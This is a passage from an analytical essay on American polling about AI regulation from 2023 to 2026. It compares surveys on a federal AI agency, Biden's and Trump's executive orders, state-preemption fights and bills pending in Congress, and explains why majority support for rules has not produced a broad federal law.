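Framing changed how many people supported regulation or a pause, but opponents did not outnumber supporters in any of these polls. Respondents also distinguished between policies rather than endorsing any restriction. In Public First's poll, the FDA-like agency was popular, but 48% called a ban on new AI research a bad idea and only 24% a good one, and opinion on a tax on AI models was evenly split. Kacholia reports that 56% of likely voters wanted to slow AI progress even if this hurt short-term growth and international competitiveness.

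Repeated polls point the same way, but they are weaker evidence than they might seem. Data for Progress asked about a federal agency again in September and got the same result as in March, 62% to 27%. Like Morning Consult's polls, this comparison shows only the net change. To find out how settled opinions were, a pollster would have had to ask the same people twice.

Support came from both parties but was uneven. AI Impacts describes Democrats and Republicans as similarly supportive of regulation, which fits YouGov's general question better than it fits the polls on a federal agency. Data for Progress found that supporters of an agency outnumbered opponents by 63 points among Democrats and 18 among Republicans, and in Monmouth's poll most Republicans did not support one. Dupont and colleagues report majority support in every group they tested, but that is hard to reconcile with 50% support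 overall. They may have meant that more people in each group called the agency a good idea than a bad one.

Vanderbilt's poll gives some idea of how partisan arguments might affect support. It found that 77% of adults, including 65% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats, supported a dedicated team of AI experts in government. Another question asked whether government experts or private contractors should provide the expertise. It presented the argument that government was already too big, and a reply about contractors' fees and self-interest. Overall, 62% still chose government experts, including 44% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats. Support was therefore 21 points lower among Republicans than on the first question, and 4 points lower among Democrats. The questions offered different choices, so the argument may not account for the whole 21-point difference.

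## What happened to policy and public opinion after 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023, the day after Morning Consult finished the Axios poll in which regulating AI ranked 11th of 15 priorities. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies training the most powerful models report on their training runs, how they protect the models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. It also directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Federal agencies that fund biological research had to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

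The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* found that 69% of 1,132 registered voters supported President Biden's executive order on AI and 15% opposed it. Among Republicans, 64% supported it, even though a Democratic president had signed it. Many respondents wanted the government to go further. For example, 61% would have extended the DNA screening rule to companies without federal funding, and 12% would not. AIPI ran the poll itself on the survey platform Lucid. Because the order was new and long, most respondents were probably judging AIPI's description of it.

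Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, despite bipartisan support for it. An executive order directs federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it without a vote in Congress.

### The delay in Congress

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI with company executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups to prepare for legislation. In May 2024, he and three other senators published a roadmap that left committees to write the bills. No broad law followed, but in 2025 Congress passed the narrower Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

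In November 2023, Axios wrote that the public's lack of urgency suggested Congress "might punt regulatory decisions until after the 2024 election". Congress did wait, but it is harder to confirm that public opinion was the reason. Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, so any law needed support from both parties in an election year, and greater public urgency might not have changed the outcome. The delay also continued for two years after the election, and the first major AI proposal to reach a Senate vote in that time would have stopped states from regulating AI.

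### Attempts to stop the states

In spring 2025 House Republicans added a 10-year ban on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill, a package of tax and spending measures. They used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, so they did not need Democratic votes. Senator Ted Cruz led the push for the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise on it, but according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she abandoned it less than 24 hours later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

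The count exaggerates how much senators disliked the idea, since Cruz also voted to remove the ban once it had clearly lost. In September Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium, as Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. The order could not repeal any state law by itself.

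### Federal bills in 2026

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the year's most ambitious proposal, the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's part in it. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

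On 23 July Obernolte and the Republican Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its first cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would require independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. This bill too aims to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones.

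By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Trahan and the Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. But News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported on 28 September that the only measure with a plausible chance before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs.

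Democrats won both houses in those elections and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. As of early December 2026, there is still no broad federal AI law. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A new bill will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

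### How opinion moved

Few pollsters asked the same question in 2023 and again later. Fox News did, and found that the share of registered voters who thought AI was good for society rose from 38% in April 2023 to 43% in June 2025. The share who thought it was bad barely changed, from 46% to 47%. With about 1,000 voters in each poll, the margin of error for the change is at least 4.4 points, so the rise is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

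Voters' first reactions to AI, in their own words, changed more. Negative and positive reactions both rose 8 points, to 43% and 26% respectively, as more people formed a view.

Confidence that the government could regulate AI properly was almost unchanged overall, at 39% in 2023 and 38% in 2025, but it fell from 50% to 30% among Democrats and rose from 31% to 52% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between those polls, so many voters were probably judging the president in office rather than the government's technical ability.

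In February 2025, Morning Consult repeated a Pew question about chatbots for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 58% of 2,076 registered voters worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots, and 24% worried more that it would go too far. Pew's figures in July 2023 were 67% and 31%. The apparent fall comes from a "don't know" option, which 18% chose in ARI's poll and Pew had not offered. Among people who took a side, 68% in Pew's poll and 71% in ARI's worried more about too little regulation. The samples also differ, since Pew asked only adults who had heard of ChatGPT. If ARI's questions came in the order listed, its respondents had just considered chatbots that form romantic relationships with users or encourage self-harm.

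| Question | 2023 | Later | Can the two be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News: AI is good for society | 38% (April) | 43% (June 2025) | Yes |
| Fox News: confident that government can regulate AI properly | 39% (April) | 38% (June 2025) | Yes |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (August) | 50% (June 2025) | Yes |
| Pew, then ARI: government will not go far enough on chatbots | 67% (July) | 58% (February 2025) | Only after leaving out the undecided |
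| Fox News: federal regulation of AI | 76% "very" or "somewhat" important (April) | 77% "extremely" or "very" urgent (May 2026) | No |

The last row comes from *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). The two totals are almost equal, but the 2026 total counts only stronger answers. The 2023 total includes people who answered "somewhat important", while the 2026 total includes only those who answered "very urgent" or "extremely urgent". In 2026, 40% of respondents chose "extremely". Feeling has probably intensified, although importance and urgency differ and the size of the change is unknown. Balara also reports that 80% of voters, and 77% of Republicans, would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

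Other polls from 2026 found similar attitudes. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly two thirds, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The government hasn’t done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say*). An October AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

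Support for an AI agency looks higher than it did in 2023, when between 50% and 70% backed one. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports 74% support in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll. But that question was about a "bipartisan" agency, which is likely to appeal to people who distrust whichever party is in power, so the increase may be due more to the wording than to a change in opinion.

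### Politico's own poll of 2026

In spring 2026 Politico published AI results under the name "The POLITICO Poll". Only 13% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market rather than regulate it, according to a blog's repost of Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda*. About three in four wanted the government to either impose strict regulations or set broad principles for companies to work out. These two answers allow for very different laws, and companies that oppose strict rules could accept broad principles. Among Trump's voters, 42% said AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 42% said the reverse.

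This poll does not continue the Politico–Morning Consult series. The reposted article does not name any polling company. Public First may have conducted the poll. *New Polling for Politico on Tariffs* (Walkden, 2025) reports that the company surveyed US adults for Politico in July 2025, but that survey was about trade, so it does not establish who conducted the AI poll. There is also no known Politico figure from 2023 to compare with the 13%.

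A May 2026 Morning Consult poll of 750 Republican voters, conducted for ARI, also found little support for leaving AI companies alone. In ARI's *AI Models Republican Voter Survey topline* (2026), 85% supported independent audits of advanced AI companies and 7% opposed them. When asked how the government should approach "risky AI systems", half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose "neither". The question offered no lighter rule, so the combined 91% for the two strict options overstates Republican demand for checks before release.

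### National rules or state rules

Two other Morning Consult polls of registered voters appear to contradict each other. In the June 2025 poll for the industry group TechNet, 76% preferred a single national AI policy to state ones. Morning Consult conducted the second, *National Tracking Poll* (2025), six months later for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. In that poll, 57% of 1,800 voters said states should be able to pass AI laws, 24% said they should not, and 18% were unsure.

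Each question suited its sponsor. TechNet asked who should make policy, while Tech Oversight asked whether to forbid states to act. Tech Oversight's question came after one about technology executives dining at the White House, and it overstated the legal effect of Trump's December order by saying that the order "restricts states from enacting their own laws".

Politico's poll, which had no such sponsor, also found a preference for national rules. Among Trump's voters, 59% wanted the federal government to set the rules and 24% wanted the states to do so, compared with 51% and 27% among Kamala Harris's voters. Voters could reasonably prefer national rules but object to blocking state rules before national ones exist. That would reconcile the three results, though none of the pollsters tested it directly.

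### Why majority support has not produced a broad law

Opponents of strict AI regulation often argue that such rules would let China overtake the United States. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) attributes this argument to Trump, Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks. It does not seem to persuade most voters. In Swartz's survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the country might lose its lead. But Politico found that Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between safety and speed, while 54% of his other voters put safety first. Fear of China may still influence lawmakers, but it is unclear from their public arguments whether it is their real reason.

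There is better evidence for low salience. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% of voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 4% put it first or second. Two months earlier, when Fox News asked about AI on its own, 77% called federal action extremely or very urgent. A politician who ignored AI would therefore have disappointed many voters but probably lost few votes. According to Transformer's analysis of the midterms, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

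Yet low salience can't be the whole explanation. In Puck's poll, taxes also ranked first or second for just 4% of voters, and Congress had passed a major tax law the year before. Republican leaders agreed on that law and could pass it without Democrats, whereas there was no agreed bill on AI.

Lobbying spending is easier to document than its effect. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, while Nvidia spent $1.9 million, up from $80,000 a year earlier. These totals are not limited to AI regulation, and the companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic, which spent $1.01 million that quarter, later gave $20 million to Public First Action, a pro-safety political group separate from the pollster Public First, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Supporters of the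 10-year ban on state rules also lost badly in the Senate. Lobbyists may find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one, but that influence would be hard to see if the bill never reached a vote.

Party control has mattered mainly because of the Senate's rules. Outside budget reconciliation, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a bill by refusing to end debate. LawAI calculated in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass a new moratorium outside reconciliation. Politico reported in spring 2026 that many Democrats preferred to wait and see whether they regained power in November. That is direct evidence of delay for party advantage in 2026, but it does not explain the delay in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and the White House.

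People disagreed throughout the period about what an AI law should contain. In 2026 the main dispute was whether national rules should replace state ones, which divided Republicans from each other as well as from Democrats. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws, and the White House fought a Republican AI safety bill in Utah. Most of the polls that found large majorities did not ask people to choose between competing bills, so legislators can learn little from them about such disputes. Agreement can be much lower when pollsters ask about specific choices. Balara reports that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone, with six in ten Democrats on one side and six in ten Republicans on the other.
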